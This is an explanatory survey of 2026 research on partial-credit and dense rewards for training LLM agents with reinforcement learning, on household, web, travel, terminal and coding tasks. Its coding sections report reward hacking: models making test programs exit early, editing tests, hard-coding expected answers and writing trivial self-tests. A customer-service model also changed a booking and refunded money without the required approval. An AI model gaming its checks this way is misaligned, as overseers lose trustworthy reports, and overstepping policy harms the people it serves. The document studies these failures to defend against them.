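After training with MiRA, the agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation. But it more often stopped with a wrong result, in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues say this is because training strongly rewards the actions that end a successful attempt, and because the model that judges success often checks that the agent has reached the right page without checking its answer. They also note that the bonus doesn't help when the agent can't reach even the first subgoal.

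Subgoals can help without rewards or further training. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1% when it checked its progress against a list of subgoals as it worked.

### Cutting a rollout at its milestones

In some environments, a simple program can detect milestones, so no second model has to judge them. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, which may involve cleaning, heating or cooling something, or finding two objects instead of one. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, types commands to move around and handle objects, and earns a reward only when it finishes the task.

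In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University and Baidu trained a small model on these tasks with GRPO. After 150 rounds, 39% of its rollouts completed at least one subgoal but failed the task. These rollouts made up about half of all failures, and GRPO gave them no partial credit.

Their method, BEACON, cuts each rollout into segments that end at milestones, such as picking up or heating an object. If the agent reaches a milestone at step $t_k$, each step $t$ in the segment before it earns

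$$r_t = R\,\gamma^{t_k - t}$$

where $R$ is a fixed reward and $\gamma$ is 0.95, so steps closer to the milestone earn more. Steps after the last completed milestone earn nothing. BEACON then compares each step's reward with the average for the same segment, using only rollouts that reached that milestone.

Suppose two rollouts pick up a mug, one after 3 steps and the other after 10, and both later fail. With $R = 1$, the average reward per step is 0.95 in the quick segment and 0.80 in the slow one, for a group average of 0.88. The rewards for all three steps in the quick segment are above this average, but only the last three in the slow segment are, so training discourages the first seven. The model can therefore learn to fetch the mug more directly even from a group in which every rollout fails.

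BEACON adds this comparison to the usual GRPO score for the whole rollout. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GiGPO, the method in the middle column, compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state:

| Steps in the shortest solution | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| 5 to 7 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
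| More than 7 | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| All tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |

BEACON's lead over GRPO is largest on the longest tasks, as expected if milestones shorten the wait for a reward. But the results come from one training run and 128 test attempts. The figures for the longest tasks are also identical to those for tasks with two objects, so the table doesn't show whether the larger lead comes from task length or task type.

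GRPO may also be better than the table suggests. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 71.4% for GRPO on two-object tasks with the same starting model, which would reduce BEACON's lead from 39 points to 22.

Cutting BEACON's rollouts at random points instead of at milestones gave 74.2% success, barely better than GRPO, so the choice of milestones matters much more than the cutting itself. Removing the comparison of final outcomes reduced success to 23.4%, far below GRPO. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent trained only on segments can learn actions that reach a subgoal but lead to failure later. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same change reduced success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, because reaching the right pages there is more closely tied to buying the right product.

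### Finding useful steps without a list

MiRA and BEACON need a person or a stronger model to define progress. Other methods infer it from the results of past rollouts, as RUDDER did.

SPA-RL is the closest to RUDDER. It trains a small network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and credits each step with the increase in the estimate. Zhang reports that the network is small enough to add almost no training overhead. *T2SPO* (2026) uses an existing prediction model instead of training a new network. It gives the model examples from successful rollouts and updates those examples during training. Its success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop were higher than those reported for GRPO.

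HCAPO uses hindsight. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the model the successful result of a rollout and measure how likely it now considers each action it took. If $h_t$ is this score for step $t$ of a rollout with $T$ steps, the step's share of the credit is

$$\rho_t = \frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k}$$

within fixed limits. If three actions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.4. The first action gets 1.5 times the usual credit and the others get 0.75 times. HCAPO adds the result to the ordinary GRPO score.

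The theory behind HCAPO instead calls for dividing each score by the probability the model gave the action before it knew the result. An action that was equally likely before and after the model knew the result would then get ordinary credit. HCAPO's shortcut can give such an action, like opening the only door in a room, extra credit just because it was predictable.

The shortcut still worked well in the experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. *GraphHCA* (2026), a later hindsight method, points out that HCAPO needs an extra pass through the language model. HCAPO also has no success to look back from when every rollout in a group fails.

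MileGPO looks for milestones by merging identical states from a group of rollouts into one map of the task, then finding states that successful rollouts passed through. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and five of the eight hold a clean mug at some point, including all four successes. The rollouts that hold the mug succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the whole group, so holding it becomes a likely milestone. A state becomes a trap if it appears only in failed rollouts and they keep returning to it. MileGPO adds credit for steps towards a milestone and subtracts it for steps towards a trap.

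Some of these milestones will be coincidences, especially in a group of eight. MileGPO therefore gives more weight to states with stronger evidence and checks whether the step into a state did better than other steps from the same starting point. It builds on GraphGPO, which has no milestones and credits steps for getting closer to the final goal. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, MileGPO succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO. With equal weights and no checks, MileGPO's success rate fell to 89.7%, below GraphGPO's.

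The credit for moving towards a milestone has no matching penalty for moving away, which was the flaw in the bicycle's bonus. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem on potentials therefore does not cover this credit. Circling is less of a danger here because MileGPO scores each step by comparing its credit with that of other steps from the same state, without adding up future bonuses.

### Four rewards for planning a trip

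Most of these papers compare a new method with older ones that differ from it in several ways. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed only the reward. Their agents worked on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a complete itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and against the user's requirements, such as a budget. The itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check.

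All four rewards arrive at the end of the rollout, so they differ in how finely they grade it:

- The dense reward adds up five scores: the share of common-sense checks passed, the share of user requirements met, a point for a perfect result on each of these, and a point for overall success.
- The semi-sparse reward keeps only the last three points.
- The sparse reward is 1 for overall success and 0 otherwise.
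- The staged reward is dense for two rounds through the training data, semi-sparse for two and sparse for the last.

A plan that meets all the user's requirements but breaks one of eight common-sense rules would earn 2.875 out of 5 from the dense reward, 1 out of 3 from the semi-sparse reward and nothing from the sparse one.

Wu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each reward, using GRPO and the same training data. These are the success rates on 1,000 test requests:

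| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse reward | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged reward | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards alone are suboptimal because they did not give the best result at any size. The table is weak evidence for that. The sparse reward trailed the best one by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 test requests, the usual 95% margin for a difference between two success rates is about 4 points, although using the same requests for every model may reduce it somewhat. The margin also does not account for variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one result for each combination of reward and size. If all four rewards were equally good, there would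 still be a 42% chance that the sparse one came first at none of the three sizes.

The claim that the best reward depends on the model's size has a little more support. The staged reward performed best for the two smaller models but worst for the largest, where it trailed the dense reward by 5.8 points. Ruling out luck would require repeated runs.

Imitation probably helps explain why the sparse reward did so well. Before reinforcement learning, each model was trained on 1,198 successful rollouts by a stronger model. This raised the largest model's success rate from 0.1% to 19.7%. If all requests were equally hard, it would have cut the share of groups in which every rollout failed from 99% to 17%. For the smallest model, that share would still have been more than half when reinforcement learning began, yet the sparse reward did about as well as the other rewards.

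The choice of training tasks mattered much more than the choice of reward. With the staged reward, the middle-sized model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% after training on hard ones alone. Partial credit early in training did not make up for the lack of easier tasks.

### What carried over to other tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven sets of factual questions, which they had to answer by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the average accuracy:

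| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense reward | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse reward | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Sparse reward | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Staged reward | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

For the largest model, the reward that worked best on travel planning transferred worst to other tasks. The model's accuracy fell on all seven question sets, though one set accounted for nearly half of the drop in the average. Wu and colleagues infer that a very dense reward makes a model specialize too much in the training task.

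The density of the reward cannot fully explain why the largest model lost accuracy, because the sparse reward also left it less accurate than imitation alone. In the smaller models, the dense reward transferred to other tasks at least as well as the sparse one. The semi-sparse reward transferred better than both at every model size, though it never performed best on travel planning itself.

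## Terminal and coding tasks: tests and hidden answer keys as measures of progress

The program that grades TravelPlanner itineraries runs a list of checks. Programmers usually write similar checks for software, in the form of tests that run the code and compare its results with the correct ones. A coding task normally counts as solved only if every test passes, but the number that pass roughly measures how far an attempt got.

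Many coding agents work in a terminal, where they type commands to read files, edit them and run programs. In 2026, two research groups gave such agents partial credit, one by counting the tests that passed and the other by comparing the agent's files with a hidden correct version.

### Counting the tests that pass

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks. In the first run, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it solved the task and 0 otherwise. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks, rose from 43.8% to 47.2% but went no higher. Another copy of the model had reached 49.4% just by imitating example solutions.

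On harder tasks, the model rarely passed every test, so pass-or-fail scoring gave 0 to attempts that met many of the requirements. The tests in the first run reported only an overall result, so partial credit required a different set of tasks. An automated system built these by lengthening simpler ones. In each round, it added steps to a task's reference solution, then extended the tests and instructions to cover them. It kept the new task only if the longer solution passed the tests in a fresh environment. Harder tasks therefore had more tests, each meant to represent a similar amount of work.

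The simplest way to give partial credit is to pay the fraction of tests passed. Yang and colleagues instead paid for the number of tests passed, $P$, on a fixed scale:

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

About 90% of their tasks have no more than 20 tests, and the median task has four. The two rewards treat the same attempts very differently:

| Tests passed | Fraction passed | Reward in T1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
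| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 |

Passing 10 tests on a long task usually takes more work than passing 2 on a short one, and a reward based on the number of tests passed reflects that. But the last test earns no more than the first, and completing half of a long task earns more than twice as much as finishing a typical one. The imbalance between tasks matters less than it seems, because the agent can't choose its tasks. T1 makes one attempt at each task per training step and compares the reward with a value function's prediction, so counting tests mainly gives long tasks more weight.

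With the new tasks and the new reward, the model reached 59.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When trained on a set of 15,000 tasks selected for quality, it reached 64.0%. These results don't show how much the partial credit helped, because the later runs also started from the imitation-trained model and used a pretrained value function. The 64.0% is also the best score among the checkpoints that the researchers tested on the benchmark during the run.

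Rewarding an agent for the number of tests it passes can encourage it to keep working for too long. In trials with a smaller model, attempts grew longer without limit as the model tried to pass more tests. The large model's attempts stopped getting longer during training, but on the benchmark it averaged 94 turns, up from 32 before reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 58% to 78% on tasks of medium difficulty, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones.

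The training system may also have discarded some of the attempts for which partial credit matters most. To save time, it started more attempts than it needed and cancelled the slowest (48 of 561 in one step). Yang and colleagues warn that this favors quick tasks over hard ones.

### Building a task backwards from its answer

Tests measure progress only on the things their author thought to check. Hu and colleagues instead built their tasks from complete answers. In TEV, a program creates a correct version of everything the task involves and then damages it, and the agent has to repair it.

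In one example, the agent must reconstruct a company's accounts. The program that generates the task creates a consistent set of figures, including $246 million in cash, and writes them into the kinds of documents a company would file. It then introduces errors, so that the annual report gives the cash as $239 million, a later correction gives $243 million, and a separate report gives $230 million for an earlier quarter. The correct figure remains in a data file, and the agent receives rules about which source to trust. The program can record the correct answer without solving the task because it created both the figures and the errors.

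The same approach provides answers for the intermediate stages. In another task, the agent has to turn six months of messy sales records into a clean database. The program can produce the correct customer table, sales table and totals, so it can grade the agent's files after every turn without a human or model judge.

Hu and colleagues made 1,170 such tasks in seven areas of computing and mathematics, with a median of six stages. Before accepting a task, they tried 14 kinds of cheating on its graders, such as submitting empty files or copies of the input, and required each attempt to score 0. They also required two separately written solutions to produce identical files.

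### A progress score that depends on earlier stages

Each task has a list of checkable results, and each result $v$ has a weight $w_v$. The weights add up to 1. A grader gives every result a score between 0 and 1, but the agent gets credit only up to the lowest score among that result and everything it depends on. If $\tilde c_v(s)$ is this limited credit when the files are in state $s$, the progress score is

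$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\, \tilde c_v(s)$$

Suppose that the agent has filled in half of the sales table correctly but has somehow written down the right totals:

| Result | Depends on | Weight | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database structure | Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer table | Structure | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sales table | Structure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Totals | Sales table | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |

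The progress score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.70. Without the limit it would be 0.85, and the agent would have a reason to guess the totals instead of repairing the data behind them.

The reward for a whole rollout is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits files that pass a strict final check and 0 otherwise, and $s_T$ is the final state of the files. The table shows an invented group of four failed rollouts, using progress scores that occurred on the database task. The last column applies the GRPO formula to the rewards:

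| Final state | Progress | Outcome reward | Full reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the structure exists | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0125 | −1.22 |
| Every table partly filled | 0.26 | 0 | 0.065 | −0.65 |
| Structure and sales table complete | 0.69 | 0 | 0.1725 | +0.51 |
| Everything complete, but never submitted | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +1.35 |

With the outcome reward alone, all four advantages would be 0. (The weight of 0.25 cancels when every rollout in the group fails, so a much smaller weight would produce the same advantages.) Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 real groups of eight rollouts on the database task. None of the 192 rollouts earned the outcome reward, but the progress scores differed within every group.

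Training divides the credit more finely than the table suggests. Each turn $t$ gets the outcome reward plus only the progress made from that turn onwards:

$$G_t = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\big(\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big)$$

If the agent overwrites a correct table and progress falls from 0.69 to 0.26, that turn loses about 0.11 unless later turns repair the damage. The algorithm compares each turn with the same turn in the group's other rollouts, because late turns would otherwise look bad just because little work remained.

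### Why the final progress stays in the reward

The progress score is a potential, and the theorem on potential-based shaping requires its final value to be set to zero. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep that value in the reward. Setting it to zero would restore the original goal, but it would also give every failed rollout the same total reward again.

Keeping the final progress changes what training rewards. A single success still beats any failure, since it earns 1.25 and a failure earns at most 0.25. But most policies succeed only some of the time, and then the ranking can change. Suppose that one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures average 0.9 on progress, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures average 0.1:

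$$0.1 \times 1.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 \approx 0.33$$

$$0.2 \times 1.25 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.27$$

Training would push the model toward the first policy, although it succeeds half as often as the second. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That is a loose limit when an untrained model solves about 3% of the tasks. In practice, near misses may be a good starting point for learning to succeed, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are.

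### How much the progress reward helped

To test the reward by itself, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on the same tasks with different rewards. They then gave it 18 tasks written by experts, with five attempts at each. The test tasks had their own graders, which also give partial scores:

| Training reward | Mean score | Solved within five tries | Computing time per step (GPU-hours) |
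|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 0.06 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| Outcome and current progress | 0.29 | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Outcome and change in progress | 0.29 | 0.11 | 9.0 |

With 18 tasks, 0.06 means one task solved and 0.11 means two, a difference of one task. The rise in the mean score is based on more data, but the researchers used only one random seed. The saving in computing time is larger. Training discards groups in which every reward is the same and generates new ones, and it has to do this far more often when only the outcome is rewarded.

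The method in the third row of the table rewards each turn with the progress score at that point, even if the turn achieved nothing. An agent can therefore collect the same reward repeatedly by staying in a promising state, and more of its rollouts ran out of space before it submitted anything. Rewarding the change in progress removes this incentive.

Given five tries per task, a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, went from solving three of the 18 tasks to solving five, the same number as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it was less reliable, succeeding on 16% of attempts compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra.

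The largest model, with 320 billion parameters, mainly became more reliable. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its success rate per attempt rose from 29% to 37%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries stayed at 56%. These results provide little evidence that partial credit helps a model learn tasks it always fails, which is its intended purpose.

### Points for looking busy

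TEV credits a command only if it improves the files. A cruder reward credits actions that usually accompany good work. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the results of using such a reward on SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix real bugs in large programs.

Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 of these faults. In the first run, the model earned a reward only for passing tests, and almost every attempt failed. Within 30 steps, its replies had shrunk to about four tokens. Over the next five runs, Verma changed the training method and added points for activity, such as editing files, running tests and producing a patch.

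These points made rollouts in the same group score differently, so the model again had something to learn from. The last run stayed stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model became no better at repairing faults. According to Verma, it made more edits and ran more tests without solving anything, because the reward "pointed at activity rather than repair".

The logs support only part of this explanation. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, so the model was not getting better at earning the points. Verma also blames the model's limited ability, the small number of tasks and the difficulty of telling which of about ten turns had mattered. The run shows that differences between rollouts are not enough for learning a task, but it does not show that this model would have learned with a better progress reward.

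The activity points are proxies that the agent controls directly, since it can edit a file whether or not it has found the fault. A passing test is better evidence of a repair, as long as the agent can't make it pass without fixing the fault.

### Passing tests without solving the task

Coding agents have found many other ways to pass tests without solving the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report that a model in training learned to make the test program exit early, so that the program appeared to succeed without running all the tests. The trick spread across the training tasks until the researchers fixed the flaw.

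*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents exploit tests instead of following instructions. It changes the tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring what it was asked to do. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of altered SWE-bench tasks. The models' methods included editing the tests and writing code that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected answers.

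Hiding the tests prevents the first trick and makes the second harder, but it doesn't help if the tests are too weak or require something the instructions don't mention. Yang and colleagues had a language model look for such faults in their tasks. The model accepted only 5,902 of 15,000 tasks in its first full review. The researchers then corrected the instructions of 6,875 tasks and reviewed them again.

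Hu and colleagues also had a language model write the final check from the files the agent can see, without the hidden answer. During training, they had to discard 88% of groups because every reward in the group was the same, and the trained model scored 0.24, no better than before training. A hidden answer makes grading more accurate, but testing the grading against 14 known kinds of cheating does not rule out other kinds.

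### An agent that writes its own tests

Hidden tests are not always available. Programmers often write tests before the code that must pass them, and an agent that does both can make its own job easier. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") by having a language model read a description of a function, write tests for it, and then write the code. The final reward depended on whether the code passed the model's own tests.

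When a model writes its own tests and is rewarded for passing them, ordinary reinforcement learning also gives the test-writing step credit for that reward. If the model's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time, training favors trivial tests, even though they make it harder to tell whether the code works. No single step has to look like cheating, because the reward for writing an easy test comes only later, when the code passes it.

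MONA cuts the connection between the steps. An overseer rates the tests when the model writes them, according to how useful they are likely to be, and that rating is the only reward for the first step. The later result affects only the code-writing step:

| Tests the model writes | Chance that its code passes | First-step reward, ordinary training | First-step reward, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 60% | 0.60 | 0.9 |
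| Trivial | 95% | 0.95 | 0.2 |

The numbers are invented, but the experiment followed this pattern. Ordinary training led the model to write easier tests, so its reward rose without a matching improvement in the code. With MONA, it kept writing useful tests, and its code worked better.

The overseer rates each step, so the reward is dense, and the overseer is supposed to consider the future when giving the rating. But the model's reward doesn't depend on whether the overseer was right. If an unusual step would lead to a much better program and the overseer doesn't see why, the model gets no credit for it, however well the program turns out. MONA therefore gives up some of reinforcement learning's power, such as AlphaZero's ability to find moves no human teacher would have recommended. It also doesn't stop a model from misleading the overseer within a single step.

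TEV needs this protection less because the agent doesn't help write the answer it is graded against. TEV can therefore safely give early turns credit for later progress, which is the credit that MONA removes.

### Rewarding only the final records

Partial credit isn't always necessary. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft project, trains customer-service agents with a reward that depends only on the records they leave behind. In Microsoft's example, an agent told a traveler it had added a request for a quiet room, but the special-requests field was still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might have counted this as a success.

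*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes the opposite mistake. A traveler asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room anyway, refunded money and marked the request as solved. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts.

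Rewarding completed steps could have made this worse, because updating the room and issuing the refund look like progress. The final reward is pass or fail, according to the environment's documentation on Hugging Face.

The benchmark has 507 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the project, gives the results before and after training with GRPO:

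| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model became much more consistent, but the number of tasks it could solve at all fell slightly. Microsoft's post describes the benchmark tasks as a different kind of work from the training tasks. PyTorchKR points out that the project's code page makes the weaker claim that the tasks are new but come from the same areas of business.

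A pass-or-fail reward was enough here partly because the researchers ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 for training on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. If a model solves a task half the time, all eight rollouts in a group will fail only once in 256 groups. TEV's 27-billion-parameter model was also Qwen3.8-27B, but it solved only about 3% of TEV's tasks before training. Even if every task had been equally hard, about 77% of groups of eight would have contained no success.

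## Text-based household tasks: how a small bonus took over training

When every rollout in a group fails, even a tiny bonus determines what the model learns. According to Hu and colleagues, TEV's progress score is safe to use as that bonus only because it measures exact progress towards a known answer. Most tasks have no known answer. The agent's predictions provide a signal that is easier to obtain, because the environment shows what happened after every action and a program can check whether the agent predicted it.

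Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied a bonus for accurate prediction in 74 training runs. In the standard set-up, the bonus destroyed the agents' ability to do the task. Accurate prediction seems a reasonable proxy for competence because an agent that understands its surroundings should predict them well.

### A bonus worth a hundredth of a success

Most of the runs used ALFWorld, the set of household tasks on which BEACON learned from milestones. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with four rollouts per task and up to 50 turns per rollout. The reward was 10 points for completing the task and 0 for failing, minus 0.1 for each invalid action.

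At every turn, the model also predicted where it would be next, whether it would see any objects and what state a container would be in. A program compared this with the next observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in the score,

$$\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1. Over a whole rollout the changes cancel, leaving $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is never more than 0.1. A failed rollout could therefore never earn as much as a successful one.

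The theorem for potential-based shaping does not cover this bonus, despite the resemblance, because the score depends on the model's own predictions as well as the state of the household.

Wang kept the signal fixed and varied how training used it, with comparison runs that had no bonus, a random bonus or a different way of calculating advantages. Before the runs finished, Wang published digital fingerprints of predictions about the results, so that nobody could reword them afterwards. Wang's success rates below come from 140 test games, or 200 on the simulated shop WebShop. The exceptions are labelled "training scores" and average the last six checks during training, usually of 32 games each.

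### Perfect predictions, no finished tasks

On ALFWorld and WebShop, all eleven runs that kept the bonus and GRPO's usual formula collapsed. On a third, synthetic task, the model hardly succeeded even without a bonus, so there was little success to lose. These are the main ALFWorld runs:

| Model size | Final success without the bonus | Best check with the bonus | First check with no successes | Final success with the bonus |
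|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 18.8% | Step 30 | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 34.4% | Step 85 | 0.7% |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 40.6% | Step 65 | 0.0% |

The two larger models improved at first, then got steadily worse at the tasks as their predictions approached 100% accuracy. In a replay of 12 games, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited an average of 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made far fewer invalid actions than the healthy model, so a developer who tracked only prediction accuracy and invalid actions would have thought the model was improving.

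Wang compares this with the "dark room problem" in neuroscience. The problem is to explain why an animal doesn't retreat to a dark room where nothing happens, if its brain's aim is to avoid surprise. The trained agents did something very similar, because an agent that stays in one place and repeats itself can easily predict what it will see next.

### How the weight cancels

Suppose all four rollouts in a group fail and their total changes in prediction score are $s_1$ to $s_4$. Ignoring penalties, each reward is $\lambda s_i$, so GRPO's formula gives an advantage of

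$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The weight has disappeared. With scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a bonus a hundred times smaller has exactly the same effect:

| Score | Reward with a weight of 0.1 | Reward with a weight of 0.001 | Advantage with either weight |
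|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.0008 | +1.34 |

If the first rollout succeeds instead, its 10 points dominate the calculation. With a weight of 0.1, the three failures all have advantages of about −0.58, differing by less than 0.01. The bonus has almost no effect in that group, but it alone determines the advantages in groups without a success.

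Wang's training code made this worse because it pooled up to 200 single steps from the four rollouts and compared them with each other, instead of comparing the four totals. Suppose the prediction score alternates between 0 and 1. The bonuses then alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, which nearly cancel over the rollout. But if the pool contains equal numbers of each, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those for success and failure in an evenly divided group. Pooling also allows more extreme advantages. An advantage can't exceed 2 among four values, but it can reach about 14 among 200, and Wang measured values of 5 to 9.

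As the model moves towards predictable situations, it completes fewer tasks, so more groups contain only failures. The bonus then controls more of the training and pushes the model further towards predictable situations. In a run with eight rollouts per group, the share of all-fail groups eventually reached 100% and stayed there. By then the predictions were nearly perfect, so the bonus hardly varied either, and no training signal remained to move the model back towards the task.

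### Testing the explanation

If the weight cancels, reducing it should not help. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 with the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest advantages were about 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3, and the training scores ended at 1%, 0% and 1%.

This test has a gap because the penalty for invalid actions was in the same pool. If the penalty had caused most of the variation, changing the bonus weight would also have made no difference. (A bonus weight of 0.001 would probably have been too small to matter next to the penalty.) But runs with the penalty and no bonus never collapsed, so the penalty alone can't explain the failure.

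Wang also removed each of the three suspected ingredients in turn: the bonus, the division by the standard deviation, and the all-fail groups. Removing any one of them prevented the collapse:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 42.9% |
| Bonus | 0.7% |
| Bonus, all-fail groups removed | 40.7% |
| Bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
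| No bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Each result comes from a single run and, except for the one near zero, has a margin of error of about 8 points. Wang considers removing all-fail groups only a partial cure, because the run that did this had a training score about 10 points below that of the run without a bonus. In the 140-game test, the gap was only about 2 points. The last two rows show no sign that the bonus helped, even when it was safe.

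Results with other training algorithms narrow down the cause further. The bonus also led to collapse with GiGPO, which still divides by a group's standard deviation, but not with three methods that avoid this, including one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. These were also single runs.

Calculating a separate advantage for the bonus and capping that advantage prevented the collapse, but success rates were only 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs. Verma separated rewards in a similar way in four versions of a search agent, and none beat the original. Verma's explanation is that the rewards were correlated, so adjusting each one separately produced updates that partly cancelled each other out.

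Nothing Wang tried rescued a model once it had collapsed, including removing the division by the standard deviation. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero worked only when it reached zero during the early period of improvement. A warning rule based on less varied output, near-perfect predictions and rollouts that hit the turn limit detected three later collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance.

### A rule for dangerous bonuses, and where it failed

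Wang proposes a variance criterion for judging other frequent rewards. A reward is dangerous under GRPO if it keeps varying within a group while that variation dominates the advantages, and its size and frequency matter much less.

This also applies to WebShop, where groups rarely fail completely in the strict sense because the task gives partial scores. The bonus still reduced success from 60.0% to 0.5% with a small catalogue and from 28.5% to 0.5% with a large one. Wang attributes this to task scores sometimes varying so little within a group that the bonus dominated.

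Several predictions failed, and Wang revised the criterion in response:

| Reward | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction accuracy | Safe, because improvement stops once accuracy is perfect | Accuracy levelled off at 92% and the reward kept varying; 32.1% success |
| Accuracy on recall questions | Harmless, because recall soon becomes perfect | Recall improved slowly and the reward kept varying, but success was a normal 44.3% |
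| Random numbers that vary as much as the bonus | Collapse | A training score of 23.4%, but no collapse |

The first result led Wang to consider variation throughout training instead of only at the end. By that standard, the recall reward should have done harm, but it didn't. The random reward led to a second condition for collapse, that the model must be able to influence the reward. The two conditions together still aren't sufficient, because the accuracy and recall rewards met both without causing a collapse.

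Wang also expected larger models to collapse later, but the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed before the 4-billion one. The criterion is useful for deciding what to monitor, but the results it fits also shaped it, so that fit is weak evidence that it would identify a safe reward in advance.

### Learning from predictions without rewarding them

Predictions can also enter training as an auxiliary loss, an extra objective alongside the reward. The model practices writing the correct description of the next observation, as in pre-training, and its reward still depends only on the task. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate considerably, but so did practicing nonsense:

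| Text the model practiced writing | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42.9% |
| None, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6% |
| The correct next observation | 68.6% |
| Observations shuffled between steps | 81.4% |
| Random words in the same format | 87.1% |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% |

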